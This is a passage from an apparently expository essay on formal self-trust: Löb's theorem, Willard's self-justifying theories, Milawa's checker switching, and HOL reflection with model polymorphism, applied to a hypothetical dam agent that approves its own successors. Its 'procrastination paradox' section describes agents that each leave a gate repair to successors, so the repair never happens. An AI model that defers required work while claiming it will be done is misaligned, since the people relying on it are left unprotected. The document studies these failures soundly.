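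Results of this kind are useful mainly for proofs that nobody has found yet. An existing proof in S₃ is also a proof in Peano arithmetic, so anyone who reasons in Peano arithmetic can accept its conclusion without knowing that S₃ is consistent. With suitable truth formulas, Peano arithmetic also proves "if S₃ proves φ, then φ" for each φ. If the agent at the dam reasons in Peano arithmetic and has a model of the river in the language of arithmetic, it could therefore approve a successor that acts only on proofs in S₃, before those proofs have been found.

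The agent would have to choose the limit in advance. If the successor later found a proof that needed S₄, it would have to ignore the proof or refer it to its parent. Each further approval would also lower the limit, as in the chain of agents from T₅ down to T₀.

### Theories that assert their own consistency

Dan Willard, a logician at the State University of New York at Albany, spent more than 25 years on theories that are too weak for Gödel's theorem to apply. Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, calls a theory self-justifying if it is consistent and has a theorem stating that it is. He takes a theory α and uses a self-referential construction to add the axiom

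"there is no proof of 0 = 1 from α together with this sentence"

If α is Peano arithmetic, Gödel's argument applies to the enlarged theory and shows that it is inconsistent. Willard found weaker theories that stay consistent when the axiom is added. Such an enlarged theory proves its own consistency in one line, by citing the axiom. The substantial proof, which shows that adding the axiom creates no inconsistency, is done outside the theory. Willard compares the axiom to an instinctive faith and says it is less than a full proof.

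These theories have no axiom that every two numbers have a product (that multiplication is total), though they can prove facts about the products that do exist. The axiom matters because repeated multiplication produces large numbers very quickly. Starting from 2, a hundred squarings give 2^(2^100), which has about 2^100 binary digits, while a hundred doublings give a number with only about a hundred digits. Roughly speaking, Gödel's argument requires the theory to prove that if one proof exists, so do certain much longer proofs. Without the axiom, the theory cannot prove that numbers large enough to encode those longer proofs exist.

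The form of proof also matters. Willard's theories with addition have an axiom stating only that no semantic tableau proves a contradiction. A tableau proof of φ starts from ¬φ and splits into cases until every branch contains a sentence and its negation. It has no modus ponens, so it cannot prove a lemma and then apply it. Tableaux yield the same theorems as ordinary proofs but can be much longer, and a weak theory may be unable to prove that every ordinary proof has a tableau counterpart. Willard also showed that the consistency axiom leads to a contradiction if tableaux may assume φ ∨ ¬φ for every φ. A tableau can then prove any lemma φ by refuting ¬φ on one branch, and use φ on the other.

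The limit is much lower for proofs that use modus ponens. Some theories can assert that these proofs are consistent too, but no natural theory can if it proves even that every number has a successor.

Despite these restrictions, the theories keep much of ordinary arithmetic. For any extension of Peano arithmetic, Willard constructs a self-justifying theory that proves versions of all the extension's theorems of the form "every number has property P", where P is mechanically checkable. Given a computable model of the river, the claim that the town never floods has this form. *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program* (Willard 2018) argues that practical problems do not require short proofs that numbers like 2^(2^100) exist. Willard thinks a reasoner, "whether computerized or human", does need some knowledge of its own consistency to explain why it should study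 its own thinking.

Such a theory could in principle verify part of a realistic checker. If the checker writes out a derivation as it works, then it is correct when every complete record of an accepting run contains a valid derivation, which can be checked mechanically for each record. If Peano arithmetic proves this, the corresponding self-justifying theory proves a version of it. But to prove that the checker always finishes, the theory would have to prove that a record exists for every input. A theory that cannot prove that products always exist cannot even prove in general that the result of a substitution, t[u/x], exists, because joining two strings of digits gives a number about as large as the product of the two numbers.

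Another limitation is that the consistency axiom in a self-justifying theory with addition covers tableau proofs, which do not use modus ponens. Modus ponens is one of HOL Light's rules, the application rule plays the same role in Coq and Lean, and the libraries of all three consist of lemmas for use in later proofs. Such a theory could justify trust in a checker of tableau proofs, but the checker's users would have to derive every theorem from the axioms without lemmas. The self-justifying theories that do cover modus ponens cannot prove that every number has a successor.

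An agent would also have difficulty using the axiom to approve a successor. With ordinary proofs, a consistent theory is reliable about floods, because if it proved Good(b) when Good(b) was false, it could also refute Good(b) by calculation and would contradict itself. But a tableau system has no rule for combining the proof and the refutation into a proof of 0 = 1. A theory without multiplication may also be unable to prove that the full written-out calculation exists.

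## Can a prover replace its own checker without stronger axioms?

A designer can also keep the theory as it is and require less of a new checker. The program proves that anything the new checker accepts has a proof the old checker would accept, perhaps a much longer one, rather than proving that it is true. Milawa, a theorem prover that Jared Davis built for his doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin, replaces its own proof checker ten times this way.

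*A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (Davis 2009) describes Milawa, a prover modeled on ACL2, which engineers use to verify hardware and software. ACL2 has no small kernel, so an error in its complicated simplification procedures can make it accept a false theorem. Milawa has similar procedures, but it starts with a checker that accepts only the most primitive proof steps. Milawa uses a simple logic of recursive functions, and nearly every function in the logic is also a Lisp program. A proof checker is such a function, so Milawa can prove theorems about proof checkers.

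### The switch command

Milawa's kernel has 1,700 lines of Lisp, and the first 800 define the initial checker, called Level 1. Users can ask the kernel to check a theorem, to add a definition, or to switch to a new checker. The kernel carries out a switch only if the current checker has already accepted a proof of the new checker's fidelity claim. Leaving out some bookkeeping about definitions, the claim is:

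for every x, if New accepts x as a proof of φ, then there is a p that Level 1 accepts as a proof of φ

Write New(φ) for "New accepts some proof of φ", and Pr(φ) for provability at Level 1. The claim then becomes

New(φ) → Pr(φ)

A reflection axiom has the form Pr(φ) → φ, and Löb's theorem limits which of its instances a theory can prove. The fidelity claim compares two programs instead of concluding φ, so it could hold even if φ were false. If Level 1 accepted a proof of a contradiction, it would accept a proof of every statement, and every new checker would satisfy the claim. Fidelity therefore means that the new checker is conservative over the old one, and a theory can often prove this without any new axiom.

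### Three lines in one step

Two of Milawa's primitive rules are enough for an example. The propositional schema gives ¬A ∨ A for any formula A. The cut rule derives B ∨ C from A ∨ B and ¬A ∨ C. With these rules, Level 1 needs three lines to exchange the two halves of a disjunction:

1. A ∨ B, which is given.
2. ¬A ∨ A, by the propositional schema.
3. B ∨ A, by cut from lines 1 and 2, with A in place of C.

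Level 2 accepts B ∨ A directly from A ∨ B. It only checks that the conclusion is the premise with its halves exchanged.

To justify the shortcut, Davis wrote a function that takes a proof of A ∨ B and adds lines 2 and 3. He then proved that if Level 1 accepts the input, it also accepts the output, and that the output ends in B ∨ A. A similar theorem for each new rule gives the fidelity claim by induction. If every premise of a Level 2 step has a Level 1 proof, its conclusion does too, so the last line of any Level 2 proof has a Level 1 proof.

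Once Milawa has proved the fidelity claim, nobody has to run the function that writes out the longer, primitive proof. Moore explains in *Milawa* that this is because Davis has proved that the primitive proof exists. Level 2 adds 26 new rules of this kind, and some save more steps than the rule for swapping the two halves of a disjunction. One of them replaces the eight Level 1 steps needed to regroup (A ∨ B) ∨ C as A ∨ (B ∨ C).

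### Eleven levels

Davis wanted to install a checker that treats a whole sequence of proof-search procedures as one step. Its fidelity proof was too large to write out in Level 1 or even Level 2 steps, so he added intermediate levels. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) reports the size, at each level, of the proof that Milawa's evaluator, which can replace "the factorial of 5" by 120, is faithful to the logic. The sizes are in conses, the ordered pairs from which Lisp builds its data.

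| Level | What it adds | Size (million conses) | Time to check (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The primitive rules | construction failed | |
| 2 | Basic propositional rules | 8,289 | 31,451 |
| 3 | Rules for equality and basic functions | 4,310 | 5,323 |
| 4 | Groundwork for handling goals as lists of alternatives | 1,117 | 2,816 |
| 5 | Reasoning from recorded assumptions | 1,049 | 3,120 |
| 6 | The core procedure for splitting a goal into cases | 426 | 2,737 |
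| 7 | Case splitting combined with simplification of the cases | 222 | 1,874 |
| 8 | Rewriting with a record of each major step | 171 | 1,430 |
| 9 | Unconditional rewriting without the record | 129 | 440 |
| 10 | Conditional rewriting without the record | 58 | 457 |
| 11 | All remaining procedures | 27 | 163 |

The Level 1 attempt failed after allocating more than 25 gigabytes of memory. Between Levels 2 and 11, the proof shrinks by a factor of about 300 and the checking time by a factor of about 190. Davis and Myreen caution that the gain at each level depends on the proof. For instance, a proof that consists mostly of rewriting benefits little from Level 6.

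Davis planned the fidelity proofs in ACL2 and then redid them with Milawa's own search procedures, before anyone had verified those procedures. This was safe because the search only had to produce proofs that a lower level would check. The fidelity proof for Level 2, written in Level 1 steps, takes up 1.7 gigabytes. Together, the proofs for all levels contain 13,563 theorems and take up 8.4 gigabytes.

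Each fidelity proof uses the steps of the level below but always makes a claim about Level 1. For example, the proof that Level 3 is faithful is a Level 2 proof, so a Level 1 proof of the same claim exists. The theory therefore stays the same from one checker to the next, whereas the agents in the chain from T₅ to T₀ get weaker with each handover.

### What the switch relies on

Davis compares using a prover to establish its own fidelity to asking a person, "Do you ever lie?" He therefore bases trust in Milawa on Level 1, which is simple enough for people to read and criticize as they do ordinary mathematics.

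They also have to trust the switch command. After a switch, the kernel accepts φ because Level 1 has proved that a Level 1 proof of φ exists. This is the reflection rule, which is safe if the logic is 1-consistent. If it isn't, the logic might prove the false statement that Level 1 proves a contradiction. It would then also prove the fidelity claim for a checker that accepts everything.

Milawa's logic cannot prove that the switch command is safe in general. Consider a checker that accepts φ and nothing else. Its fidelity claim amounts to Pr(φ), so if Level 1 proves Pr(φ), the kernel can install this checker and accept φ. A proof that the kernel never accepts anything without a Level 1 proof, whatever switches it makes, would therefore give

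Pr(Pr(φ)) → Pr(φ)

for every φ. By Löb's theorem, Level 1 would then prove Pr(φ) for every φ, including a contradiction. Milawa can justify each of its ten switches, but the general permission to switch comes from Davis, who wrote it into the kernel.

The kernel must also run the checker that the fidelity claim describes. The claim is about functions in the logic, but the kernel runs Lisp programs, so when a user defines an ordinary function, the kernel creates the Lisp program from the same definition. Users must define Level 1 in the logic before they can state a fidelity claim, and the kernel rejects any definition that differs from the code it runs.

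### A proof from outside, down to the machine code

Davis and Magnus Myreen later verified the kernel in HOL4, a proof assistant with a logic similar to HOL Light's. They proved three things:

- Milawa's logic proves only true formulas.
- The kernel's source code follows the logic.
- Jitawa, a Lisp system that they built to run Milawa, executes the source code correctly.

For the first result, Davis and Myreen had to show that Milawa's induction rule is sound. This was fairly easy because other researchers had already proved in HOL4 that the ordinals it uses have no endless descending sequence. New definitions were harder, because they had to show that whenever Milawa has proved that a recursive definition terminates, some function satisfies it. For the second result, they wrote a tool that translates the kernel's Lisp functions into HOL4 functions and proves that both compute the same results.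 The third result is unusual because the checkers from MetaCoq and HOL Light run on OCaml's ordinary language system, whereas Milawa runs on Jitawa, which has 8,200 verified machine instructions. Davis and Myreen put the source distributions of systems like OCaml's at roughly 15 to 50 megabytes. Jitawa needs five days to run through all of Milawa's levels, about eight times as long as a leading conventional Lisp system.

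Together, the results show that when the kernel runs on Jitawa, every formula it prints as a theorem is true, whatever input it receives, including checkers that nobody has written yet. Because Milawa's logic is sound, any fidelity claim that Milawa proves is true. Anything the new checker accepts therefore has a Level 1 proof, so it is true. HOL4's logic is strong enough to prove that Milawa's is consistent, so it can justify switching checkers in general, which Milawa's logic cannot do.

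The theorem still depends on HOL4 itself, on a model of the processor, and on a small unverified program that allocates memory and handles input and output.

### Levels in Nuprl

Nuprl, a proof assistant based on type theory, makes reflection a step within proofs. Under a rule that Stuart Allen and colleagues published in 1990, each use of reflection carries a level and may rely only on lower levels. Roughly, let Prₙ(φ) mean that φ has a proof whose reflection steps all have level n or less. The rule for level n + 1 is then:

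from a proof of Prₙ(φ), infer φ

The resulting proof of φ contains a step of level n + 1, so another proof can reflect on it only with a step of level n + 2 or higher. Harrison cites Nuprl as an example of the hierarchy of provability predicates that Löb's theorem makes necessary.

Milawa's levels have a different purpose from Nuprl's, which would be necessary even with unlimited memory. Davis divided the work into eleven levels because the proofs would otherwise have been too long, and a computer with enough memory could switch directly from Level 1 to Level 11.

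A checker with even one level of Nuprl's rule, which accepts a proof of Pr(φ) as a proof of φ, would fail Milawa's test. The fidelity claim for such a checker includes Pr(Pr(φ)) → Pr(φ), which Milawa's logic cannot prove for every φ. If the logic is sound, the rule adds no theorems. Milawa therefore rejects some conservative checkers because it requires a proof that they are conservative.

### Does reflection make new proofs possible?

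Harrison argued in 1995 that nobody had demonstrated a practical need for reflection. HOL lets a program search for a proof by any method, as long as it builds the final theorem from primitive rules. Harrison found no theory or case studies to support critics' claim that this was too slow for large problems. A search may go through millions of formulas and still end in a short proof, and a program that factors a polynomial can justify its answer by multiplying the factors. Writing such a program is usually easier than proving its code correct. Harrison also pointed out that Douglas Howe had verified a rewriting system in Nuprl without a reflection rule, and thought this went further than Nuprl's work on reflection itself.

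He conceded some difficult cases, such as arithmetic with very large numbers and a method that proves geometry theorems by manipulating polynomials of very high degree.

Milawa provides later evidence that reflection can greatly reduce the work of proving. The evaluator proof could not be built at Level 1, but at Level 11 it took eight seconds to build and less than three minutes to check. However, Harrison was comparing reflection with HOL, which is a much more efficient starting point than Milawa's Level 1. Davis and Myreen note that HOL can discard intermediate steps while Milawa has to store the whole proof, and that proofs in HOL's richer logic are probably much shorter. Davis also needed the evaluator proof only because he had chosen to verify Milawa's procedures by reflection. Milawa therefore shows that reflection can make a prover with very small primitive steps practical, but not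 that a prover like HOL needs it.

### What a successor may change

Conservativity could also serve as a test for an agent's successors. An agent that may change everything except its checker can never adopt a faster checker or a better theory. A switch command like Milawa's lets it adopt a faster checker. Suppose the agent at the dam installs a successor whose checker works 190 times as fast. During a storm, the successor could finish a check in ten minutes that would have taken its parent more than a day. It might open gates that the parent would have left closed, but only based on conclusions that the parent's checker could also have accepted, given enough time and memory.

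If the successor takes an action b, the fidelity claim lets the parent conclude Pr(Good(b)), but the parent cannot infer Good(b) from that. The designers would have to permit the agent to accept conservative successors, just as Davis permitted Milawa to switch. This permission could also cover a machine that someone else built, because the fidelity claim is about the machine's checker, not the machine's origin.

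A successor cannot add axioms that Level 1 does not already prove, apart from those that come with definitions. For example, suppose a new checker accepts "Level 1 is consistent" as an axiom. Its fidelity claim would imply that Level 1 proves its own consistency. The claim would therefore also imply that Level 1 is inconsistent, by Gödel's theorem, which Level 1 can prove about itself. A sound logic does not prove its own inconsistency, so the kernel would never install the checker, however good the reasons for believing the axiom. Fallenstein and Kumar aim to allow replacement by any system that the current one proves safe, but they need to assume that very large infinite sets exist.

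The test also does not require a successor to be useful. Davis and Myreen point out that a checker that accepts no proofs could pass. At the dam, a successor with such a checker would never open a gate, even to keep the town from flooding.

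## Can trust be passed down a chain of successors?

Fallenstein and Kumar wanted a program that could install updates that change more than Milawa's switch command allows, including the rule for approving later updates. Such a program needs the principle "if φ is provable, then φ". They implemented this principle in HOL4 in 2015, and arranged their assumption about large infinite sets so that every system in a chain of successors could use it.

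Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file and that can install updates of itself. In the design with a fixed checker, every update must either leave the update mechanism unchanged or remove it, so the designers need the principle only once, when they verify the first version. If an update may change the mechanism, each version has to check how the next version will check its own successors, so the principle must also be available within the proofs that later versions find.

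### HOL inside HOL

Fallenstein and Kumar call the logic they reason about inner HOL and the logic they reason in outer HOL. A formula of inner HOL is a tree of symbols, which outer HOL treats as ordinary data. For example, the outer term Suc x, which means x + 1, corresponds to the tree

Comb (Const "Suc" (Fun Num Num)) (Var "x" Num)

Below, ⌜φ⌝ stands for the tree that represents φ.

This formalization comes from Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*. Kumar's team extended Harrison's proofs about HOL Light to the mechanisms for defining new constants and types. Their soundness theorem is:

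if inner HOL proves ⌜φ⌝, then ⌜φ⌝ is true in every model of inner HOL

A model assigns a set to each type and an element of the right set to each term, in a way that makes the axioms true. HOL can prove this theorem about itself because the theorem does not claim that any model exists. If no model existed, every formula would count as true in every model, so the theorem would hold even if inner HOL were inconsistent.

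Kumar's team assumed that the sets in a model exist instead of constructing them. Their theorems contain a type variable μ, which can stand for any type, and the hypothesis that some relation on μ obeys the usual laws of set membership. As Kumar, Arthan and colleagues had explained in *HOL with Definitions*, a construction that included an infinite set would let HOL prove its own consistency.

For finite sets, they could give a construction showing that the other laws do not contradict each other. Each whole number codes a set whose elements are the sets coded by the positions of the 1s in its binary numeral. For example, 5 is 101 in binary, with 1s at positions 0 and 2, so it codes the set containing the sets coded by 0 and 2. No number codes an infinite set, because every numeral is finite.

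Kumar's team also produced a version of HOL Light's kernel in CakeML, a programming language designed for verified programs. They proved that any theorem the kernel's functions return is true in every model. An agent that acts on proofs would need a checker like this.

### From truth in a model to truth

If ⌜φ⌝ is provable, soundness implies that a model assigns ⌜φ⌝ the set in μ that stands for "true". This alone does not establish φ. If φ is about numbers, we also need to know that the sets the model uses for numbers and addition behave like the numbers and addition of outer HOL.

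Fallenstein and Kumar define a function, to_inner, that maps each object of outer HOL to an element of μ that represents it. They don't specify which element, and require only that the function match the objects of each type one to one with the members of some set in μ. They treat truth values and functions separately because HOL's semantics already fixes which elements represent them.

They then build a model that agrees with this function. Their software goes through the user's definitions in order and gives each inner constant the representation of its outer counterpart as its meaning. The inner constant "Suc", for instance, becomes the function that takes the representation of n to the representation of n + 1. For any particular term, the software can then prove what they call a certificate theorem, such as

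the value of ⌜Suc x⌝ in the model = to_inner(Suc x)

It starts with the smallest parts, here Suc and x, and combines their certificates into one for the whole term. When the term is a formula φ, the certificate implies that if ⌜φ⌝ is true in the model, then φ holds. The full argument therefore has two steps:

1. If inner HOL proves ⌜φ⌝, then ⌜φ⌝ is true in the model, by soundness.
2. If ⌜φ⌝ is true in the model, then φ, by the certificate.

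According to MIRI's *New paper*, the main difficulty came from HOL's polymorphism, which earlier theoretical work had given little reason to worry about. In HOL a single constant, such as the one for the length of a list, works at infinitely many types. The model has to give the constant the right meaning at each type, which fails if two types have the same representations. Fallenstein and Kumar label every representation with its type and adjust the model only for the finitely many instances that φ uses.

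### The assumption

All of this requires a type μ with enough sets. Fallenstein and Kumar assume that the size of μ is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, which means that

- μ is uncountable;
- μ is larger than the set of all subsets of any smaller set;
- μ is not the union of fewer than μ sets that are each smaller than μ.

A type whose size is an inaccessible cardinal provably has a membership relation with the required properties. An inaccessible set has as many elements as it has subsets smaller than itself, so each element can encode one such subset. A weaker assumption would be enough for HOL, but set theorists have long studied inaccessible cardinals, which makes this assumption easier to judge than a list of custom-made conditions.

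The reflection theorem, for any φ that does not mention μ, is:

if μ is inaccessible and larger than ind, then (if inner HOL proves ⌜φ⌝, then φ)

Here ind is the infinite type from HOL's axiom of infinity. The theorem also applies to false statements. Let φ be "1 is not the successor of any number". Since φ is false, the theorem implies that inner HOL does not prove ⌜φ⌝ and is therefore consistent.

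A stronger version applies to infinitely many statements at once: for every number v, if inner HOL proves ⌜φ(v)⌝, then φ(v) holds. The agent at the dam needs this version to cover every action its successor might consider.

Fallenstein and Kumar suggest that their method could also give HOL a switch command. The command would require a proof that whatever the new checker accepts is true, instead of a proof of Milawa's fidelity claim. A new checker could therefore add true axioms that the old one did not have. They had not yet compared the two requirements in practice.

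### Why one use does not license the next

Suppose a parent uses the reflection theorem to approve a successor. The parent has assumed an inaccessible cardinal, but the successor's proofs are in inner HOL, which has only HOL's ordinary axioms. To approve a successor of its own, the successor would also need the reflection theorem, but it cannot meet the condition on μ.

The parent cannot apply the reflection theorem if the successor states the condition as a hypothesis. The successor would then prove formulas of the form "if μ is inaccessible, then ψ", which mention μ, and the theorem's φ must not mention μ. The model represents the objects of each type by the members of some set in μ. Every such set is smaller than μ, so representing μ itself would require μ to be smaller than itself.

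The successor can use a different type, ν, and prove "if ν is inaccessible, then ψ". This works, but the parent must then assume that ν is inaccessible and that μ is a larger inaccessible. If the successor's successor also needs an inaccessible, the successor needs two and the parent needs three. By Gödel's theorem, the parent must always assume more than the successor. An agent that starts with five inaccessibles would run out after five handovers, like the agents in the chain from T₅ to T₀.

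### Parametric polymorphism

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper on tiling agents contains a method, parametric polymorphism, for chains in which the theory never gets weaker. Give the theory T a symbol κ that stands for some whole number, without fixing which one. Then add, for every formula φ, the axiom

if κ > 0 and T proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1)

These axioms belong to T and refer to proofs in T. For a φ that does not mention κ, the axiom is Pr(φ) → φ, on the condition that κ > 0. T cannot prove that κ > 0, because it would then prove its own consistency.

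We can show from outside T, by induction, that its axioms are true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new axioms are true because their condition fails. Suppose all the axioms are true when κ is n. Then all theorems of T are true when κ is n, so if T proves φ(κ), then φ(n) is true. This is what the new axioms state when κ is n + 1, so they are true for that value too. T therefore proves no falsehoods about numbers, unlike U₀ in the infinite descending sequence, which proves that ZF is inconsistent.

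An agent can use κ as a horizon. Suppose it takes an action only if T proves that the town will stay dry for the next κ steps, and its successor follows the same rule one step later. The axiom lets the parent infer from the successor's proof about κ steps that the town will stay dry for κ − 1 steps, counted from the successor's action. Adding the parent's own step gives κ steps in total, so the parent's rule lets it install an exact copy of itself.

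The drawback is that the agent never learns how far its guarantee extends, since it cannot even prove that κ is at least 1. People who know that T is sound for every value of κ can conclude that the town will stay dry for any number of steps, but the agent cannot draw that conclusion in T.

### Model polymorphism

Model polymorphism applies the same idea to inaccessible cardinals, and its reflection principle is a theorem, with no special axioms about provability. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, had described the method on paper before Fallenstein and Kumar implemented it. It uses a count of nested inaccessibles:

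- LCA 0 P: the set P is at least as large as ind.
- LCA (n + 1) P: P is inaccessible and has a smaller subset Q with LCA n Q.

LCA t P therefore means there are t nested inaccessibles, with P as the largest. LCA t alone is short for LCA t μ.

The second ingredient counts updates:

Safe t v = "system v, and any updated versions it permits, behave safely for t updates"

Safe 0 v concerns only what v does before it replaces itself. Proving Safe (t + 1) v requires proving Safe 0 v and also Safe t w for every system w that v could install.

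Every system follows the same rule for updates. It installs w only if it has a proof in HOL of the following claim, which we can call OK(w):

for every t, LCA t → Safe t w

Fallenstein and Kumar's reflection theorem for this setting is:

for every w, if HOL proves OK(w), then for every t, LCA (t + 1) → Safe t w

The conclusion is weaker than OK(w) because it needs one more inaccessible cardinal for the same number of updates. Löb's theorem would apply if the two matched.

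To prove the theorem, suppose that LCA (t + 1) holds. The largest of the t + 1 inaccessibles provides the sets for a model of inner HOL, and the other t are small enough to be represented inside it, so LCA t is true there. If HOL proves OK(w), then by soundness OK(w) is true in this model, and therefore so is Safe t w. The certificate then gives Safe t w outside the model. The argument uses a slightly different model for each t, which is roughly where the name comes from.

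### Three updates

Suppose the designers of the dam's control system have written a first version, v₀, that follows the rule. They want to show that the town will stay safe through three updates.

1. LCA 3, which the designers assume.
2. Safe 0 v₀, by ordinary verification of what v₀ does before any update.
3. If v₀ installs a system v₁, then HOL proves OK(v₁), because v₀ follows the rule.
4. So LCA 3 → Safe 2 v₁, by the reflection theorem with t = 2.
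5. Safe 2 v₁, from lines 1 and 4.
6. Safe 3 v₀, from lines 2 and 5, since v₁ could be any system that v₀ might install.

The proof of OK(v₁) shows that two inaccessibles are enough for v₁'s two updates. Reflection raises the number needed to three, but the designers are reasoning about v₀, which has three updates ahead of it, so they still need one inaccessible per update.

The proof of OK(v₁) has to cover the case LCA 2 → Safe 2 v₁. If v₁ follows the same rule as v₀, the six lines above prove this too, with every number one lower. The same holds further down the chain:

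| System | Updates ahead | Inaccessibles assumed | What reflection provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₀ | 3 | 3 | Safe 2 v₁ |
| v₁ | 2 | 2 | Safe 1 v₂ |
| v₂ | 1 | 1 | Safe 0 v₃ |
| v₃ | 0 | 0 | Nothing, because ordinary verification is enough |

The theory is the same in every row, although the numbers fall. Every system reasons in HOL and requires a proof of OK for its successor, and OK covers all values of t. The chain therefore does not have to stop at v₃. The six lines also work with any other number in place of 3, so HOL can prove OK(v₀). That proof is what v₀ requires to accept a successor, so v₀ would accept a copy of itself, and the copy would accept another.

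### Every number of updates

To conclude that v₀ is safe for any number of updates, the designers have to assume LCA t for every t. Someone who accepts only three nested inaccessibles can conclude only that v₀ is safe for three updates.

Fallenstein and Kumar point out that standard set theory with a Mahlo cardinal provides a model of HOL in which LCA t holds for every t. They describe a Mahlo cardinal as an inaccessible with as many inaccessibles up to it as it has elements. For any t, we can therefore choose enough inaccessibles below the Mahlo cardinal to form the nested sequence that LCA t requires. The usual definition of a Mahlo cardinal is stronger than this description, but a much weaker assumption than either would be enough for the argument, namely an inaccessible with infinitely many inaccessibles below it. Fallenstein and Kumar note that set theorists often work with Mahlo cardinals,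 and that researchers have used them to justify certain definitions in type theory.

The assumption matters in practice even though v₀ uses it only as a hypothesis. If five nested inaccessibles were impossible and HOL could prove it, OK(w) would be trivially true for t = 5 and above, and v₀ could install a system that opens all the gates after its fifth update. Few set theorists expect such a proof, but v₀ has still proved only that its successor is safe if enough inaccessibles exist. The designers decided that this conditional proof is enough to justify installing the successor, just as Davis decided that Milawa may switch checkers.

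### The procrastination paradox

Kumar and Fallenstein (2017), in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, describe two ways for an agent to get self-trust wrong. An agent with too little self-trust cannot make even simple changes to itself, while one with too much reasons unsoundly about its successors, as in the procrastination paradox.

Suppose that one of the dam's gates has a crack, and the goal is for some agent to repair it eventually. Repairs are a nuisance, so each agent leaves the crack to its successors if it can prove that one of them will repair it. Otherwise it makes the repair itself. Suppose also that each agent in an endless chain can prove that whatever the next one proves is true. The first agent can then reason as follows:

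1. The second agent will either repair the gate or leave it.
2. If it leaves the gate, it has proved that a later agent will repair it.
3. Whatever the second agent proves is true.
4. So the second agent or a later one will repair the gate.

The first agent therefore leaves the gate. Every later agent leaves it for the same reason, so nobody ever repairs it, even though each agent has a proof that somebody will.

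The agents in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's infinite sequence, with theories U₀, U₁, U₂, …, would behave this way because their theories can prove that something will eventually happen when it never will. But in the chain from T₅ to T₀, the agent with T₀ trusts no successor, so it cannot reach line 4 and has to repair the gate itself.

With model polymorphism, the outcome depends on how the designers encode the repair in Safe. They might let Safe t w mean that w or one of its next t successors repairs the gate. OK(w) includes the case t = 0, in which w has no successors to rely on, so w must make the repair itself. This prevents agents from procrastinating, but also from delegating the repair.

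Designers who want to allow some delay can set a deadline. Let Safe t w mean that some agent will have repaired the gate by the tenth update, if the next t updates reach that far. An agent installed at the fourth update can then leave the gate to a successor, because t still falls with each handover. An agent installed at the tenth update must repair the gate if no earlier agent has done so.

Finally, the designers might ignore the count and let Safe t w mean that somebody will eventually repair the gate. Since this no longer depends on t, and LCA 0 is the weakest of the hypotheses, OK(w) amounts to

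LCA 0 → somebody will eventually repair the gate

For the lazy agent, which leaves the gate to its successor, the reflection argument yields this conclusion only from LCA 1. No decreasing count offsets the extra inaccessible cardinal, so the argument does not establish OK, and the agent cannot use it to get approval.

The count t therefore avoids the paradox, but it rules out goals that must be met "eventually", with no deadline. The goal of keeping the town from flooding is unaffected, because any flood would happen after some particular number of updates. An agent whose goal is to achieve something would need a deadline that its designers can justify.

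### Building the agent

Fallenstein and Kumar's paper contains the reflection theorem but no agent that uses it. According to MIRI, Fallenstein thought that people who studied only the mathematics might misjudge where the engineering problems were. The two set out to build a toy agent, with a recommended grant of $36,750 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology. Kumar (2016) explained in *AI Researcher Ramana Kumar* that existing software supported self-referential reasoning so poorly that researchers could not easily study the proposed solutions.

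They chose Botworld, a simulated grid world that MIRI had created to study self-modifying agents. Its robots can build, inspect, destroy and reprogram other robots. MIRI designed Botworld so that agents are part of the world they act on, whereas many formal models place the agent outside its environment. The task was to build a robot that could rewrite itself into a provably safe robot of the same general design. Safety might mean, for example, that a certain robot survives.

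The robot has two parts, a suggester and a verifier. The suggester can be as elaborate as its designers like, and nobody has to trust it. On each turn the robot does the following:

1. It runs a default program to get a default action and a default program for the next turn.
2. It runs the suggester, which can propose a different action and a different next program, along with a theorem.
3. The verifier checks that the theorem has the right form, which is that the proposal leads to a result at least as good as the default.
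4. If the check succeeds, the robot adopts the proposal. Otherwise it adopts the default.

Every proposal includes the robot's next program, so self-modification has to pass the same test as any other action. This fits Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's demand that an agent treat itself as part of the world. The test is also more demanding than Milawa's, which a checker that accepts nothing could pass, because it compares the proposal with a default. Kumar and Fallenstein mention that the robot could raise its minimum standard over time.

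By early 2017 they had formalized Botworld in HOL, with robots that run CakeML programs, and had designed the two-part robot. They had only partly proved that the design is correct. The library for model polymorphism was unfinished, and so was Candle, a verified theorem prover based on the CakeML kernel.

The natural way to run the suggester is for the robot to treat the suggester's code as data and execute it on demand, but giving CakeML a verified way to do this was still a research project. Kumar and Fallenstein instead copied the suggester's code into the robot's program.

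Scale was a harder problem. To prove anything about its future, a suggester needs definitions of Botworld, the measure the robot uses to compare outcomes, and the machinery for model polymorphism, all in the inner logic that Candle checks. The software from 2015 has to replay each definition when it builds the model, and its running time grew faster than the number of definitions. Work began on a second version that treats as many definitions as possible as axioms.

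Kumar and Fallenstein concluded that the robot looked possible but would take more work than they had expected. They estimated four person-years, on top of the more than 25 already put into CakeML and the other tools. These figures are for a robot in a toy world whose laws fit into a short program. Candle's developers have since finished it and verified it down to machine code, which removes one of the gaps, but Kumar and Fallenstein do not seem to have published a completed robot.

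The 2015 paper passed peer review for ITP, a conference on interactive theorem proving, and does not seem to have attracted detailed published criticism since. HOL4 has checked the proofs, so a critic would mainly have to ask whether the definitions mean what they should. Readers can compare the definitions of inner HOL and inaccessible cardinals with textbooks. Safe is only a placeholder in the theorem, and the designers of a real system would have to define it. Kumar and Fallenstein list such specifications first among the things formal methods for AI still lack.

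## What does an agent need that a proof checker does not?

Writing down the rules of a kernel's theory gives the kernel a complete specification. Nobody can specify safe behavior for a dam that way, and this is only one of the differences between a checker and the agent at the dam.

| | Verified checker | Proof-based agent |
|---|---|---|
| What it judges | Whether the rules allow a derivation | Whether an action will turn out well |
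| When it judges | After someone has found the proof | Before its successor has found any proofs |
| What it has to go on | All the rules | A description of the world that may be wrong |
| Who supplies the unproved assumption | The people who use it | The agent itself, or designers on its behalf |

Implementation correctness is therefore not enough for an agent. It needs the theorems to be true, including those that nobody has proved yet.

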